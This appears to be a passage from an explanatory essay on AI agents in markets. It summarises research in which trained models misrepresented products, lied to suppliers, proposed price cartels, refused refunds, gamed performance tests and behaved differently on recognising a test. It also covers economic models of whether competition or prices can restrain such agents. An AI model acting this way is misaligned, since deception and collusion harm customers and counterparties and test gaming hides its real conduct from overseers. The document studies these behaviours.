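Designers can correct for this by measuring what money can buy instead of the amount of money. But they then have to choose a price index, and a powerful AI would have a reason to make the goods in that index cheap and neglect everything else.

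### What AI models do to win sales

Nobody has tested an AI that runs an economy, but researchers have tested models on smaller commercial tasks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. In the sales test, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products, and 20 simulated customers said which they preferred. One method trained the model on the winning pitches, and a second also trained it to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then used another language model to check the pitches for claims that the product descriptions didn't support.

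With the second method, the trained Llama beat its original version about 56% of the time. The share of its pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a 14% increase but only about three more pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the first method. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

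El and Zou ran similar tests with election campaigns and social media posts, and harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had told the models to be truthful. The results varied a lot. After training by the first method, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often but made almost no extra sales. With the second method, the share of its social media posts that contained disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training for popularity often made these models less honest, but gains in popularity didn't always come from dishonesty.

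Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests a longer task. A model gets 500 dollars and has a year to run a simulated vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and dealing with complaints. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the newest results available that September with earlier ones.

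| Model | Average final balance | What Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

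The most profitable model was honest, so a model doesn't have to lie to do well in this test. But lying sometimes helped. For example, Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda elsewhere when it was actually paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

In another version of the test, several models run machines at the same location. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals were buying drinks for 1.50 dollars. Sol proposed that nobody sell below 2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to 2.14. If the agreement had held, a customer willing to pay 1.90 would have gone without a drink that cost the seller only 1.50. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements and paid customers only 8.54 dollars in refunds over six games. It recognised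 at one point that fixing prices might be illegal, but later proposed similar deals.

Models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper behind the test. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, the model suspected a trick. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Real businesses are also harder to run. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models start companies, and those listed have made few sales and small losses. One that sells funeral programmes has made two sales and lost 503 dollars, so it is far too small to affect market prices.

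These experiments reward sales or profit rather than surplus, which would include the customers' losses. If headphones cost 35 dollars to make and are worth 30 to a buyer, who pays 50 because the seller falsely claims they are waterproof, surplus falls by 5 dollars. But an optimiser that measures worth by what people pay would record a gain of at least 15. It would therefore have the same reason to deceive as a seller, unless it also checked what buyers thought of the headphones after using them in the rain.

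### Can competition keep AI systems honest?

Competing for approval made most of El and Zou's models worse. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that under other conditions competition can give users nearly everything they would get from a perfectly aligned AI, even if every available AI has the wrong goals.

Their example is a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Drug A would do a patient 8 units of good and drug B would do 6. Each company's AI counts the benefit to the patient, but adds 3 units for its sponsor's drug and subtracts 3 for the rival's.

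| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Good to the patient | 8 | 6 |
| Score used by company A's AI | 11 | 3 |
| Score used by company B's AI | 5 | 9 |
| Average of the two AIs | 8 | 6 |

The biases cancel, so the average matches the doctor's own goal. If company B's AI misled the doctor into prescribing drug B, company A's AI would get 3 instead of 11, so it would have a strong reason to reveal the truth.

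The key assumption is that some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's. In symbols,

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world, where u is the user's utility, each U is one AI's utility, the w's are weights that can't be negative, c is a constant and ε is a small error. No single AI has to be close to the user. In tests on ethical judgements, film ratings and opinion polls, Collina and colleagues found mixes of models that matched people better than the best single model did.

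The assumption fails if all the AIs share a bias. Suppose exercise would do the patient 9 units of good, but both companies' AIs also add 4 units for prescribing any drug at all. Company A's AI scores exercise at 9, drug A at 15 and drug B at 7. Company B's AI scores exercise at 9, drug A at 9 and drug B at 13. No mix of the two AIs' scores puts exercise first, so neither AI has a reason to recommend it. A shared bias like this is plausible when every seller profits from more consumption.

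The proofs also assume much more about users than El and Zou's experiment does. In the proofs, the doctor either knows how each AI will conduct a conversation or can evaluate each one and pick the best. El and Zou's customers saw only the pitches, so a false claim could win. Competition therefore seems most promising where users can check results, as a doctor can by seeing whether patients recover. It also serves only the user, so the pupils near the rail yard would gain nothing if the competing AIs all advised the delivery company.

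### When do prices discipline AI agents?

Pinter asks whether ordinary prices could restrain AI agents after firms have put them to work. In the model, each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The agent cares about its firm's profit and also about its test score. It diverts capacity until

m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = (score from one more unit of diversion),

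where m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after any economy-wide loss.

If agents at every software firm start gaming their tests, the firms get less useful work from AI and need fewer human engineers, so engineers' wages fall. Because useful AI work is now scarce and engineers are cheaper to hire, each extra unit of useful AI work earns more profit, which gives the agents a stronger reason to return to it. Price changes do discipline the agents, but workers bear part of the cost through lower wages.

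Shared risk weakens this effect. Pinter assumes that diversion makes a large common loss more likely, for example because a fault at one firm spreads to others. The loss would reduce profits but leave test scores unchanged. Suppose another unit of capacity would earn 10 in profit or 8 in score. If firms expect to keep all their profit, the agent does useful work. If they expect to keep only 70%, the work is worth 7, so the agent games the test instead. That raises the risk further and gives other agents the same reason to game the test.

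The same economy can therefore settle in very different states. With one set of numbers, Pinter finds stable outcomes in which agents divert about 3% or 87% of their capacity. A third outcome, at 35%, is unstable. This example assumes that a common loss would destroy 99% of output, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

To get more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four language models for three assessments each. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. None of these central answers produces a second, worse equilibrium. But they are guesses from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question. Two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios also put the chance of a common loss much higher, at about 68% and 83%.

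So far, each agent has been too small to affect wages and has treated them as fixed. Pinter also considers one controller that directs the AI at many firms, as a large provider might. When it diverts capacity, wages fall at all the firms it serves, and the savings partly make up for their lost output. If wages take 40% of income and the controller serves every firm, this effect alone cuts its reward for useful work by 40%.

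However, the controller also takes into account that diversion endangers all its clients' profits, whereas a small agent ignores its own tiny contribution to the shared risk. If the danger is serious, a single controller may divert less than many separate agents would, so Pinter's result doesn't show that size always makes an AI behave worse. This restraint depends on the controller caring about its clients' profits, and the model gives it no reason to care about the workers whose wages it can lower.
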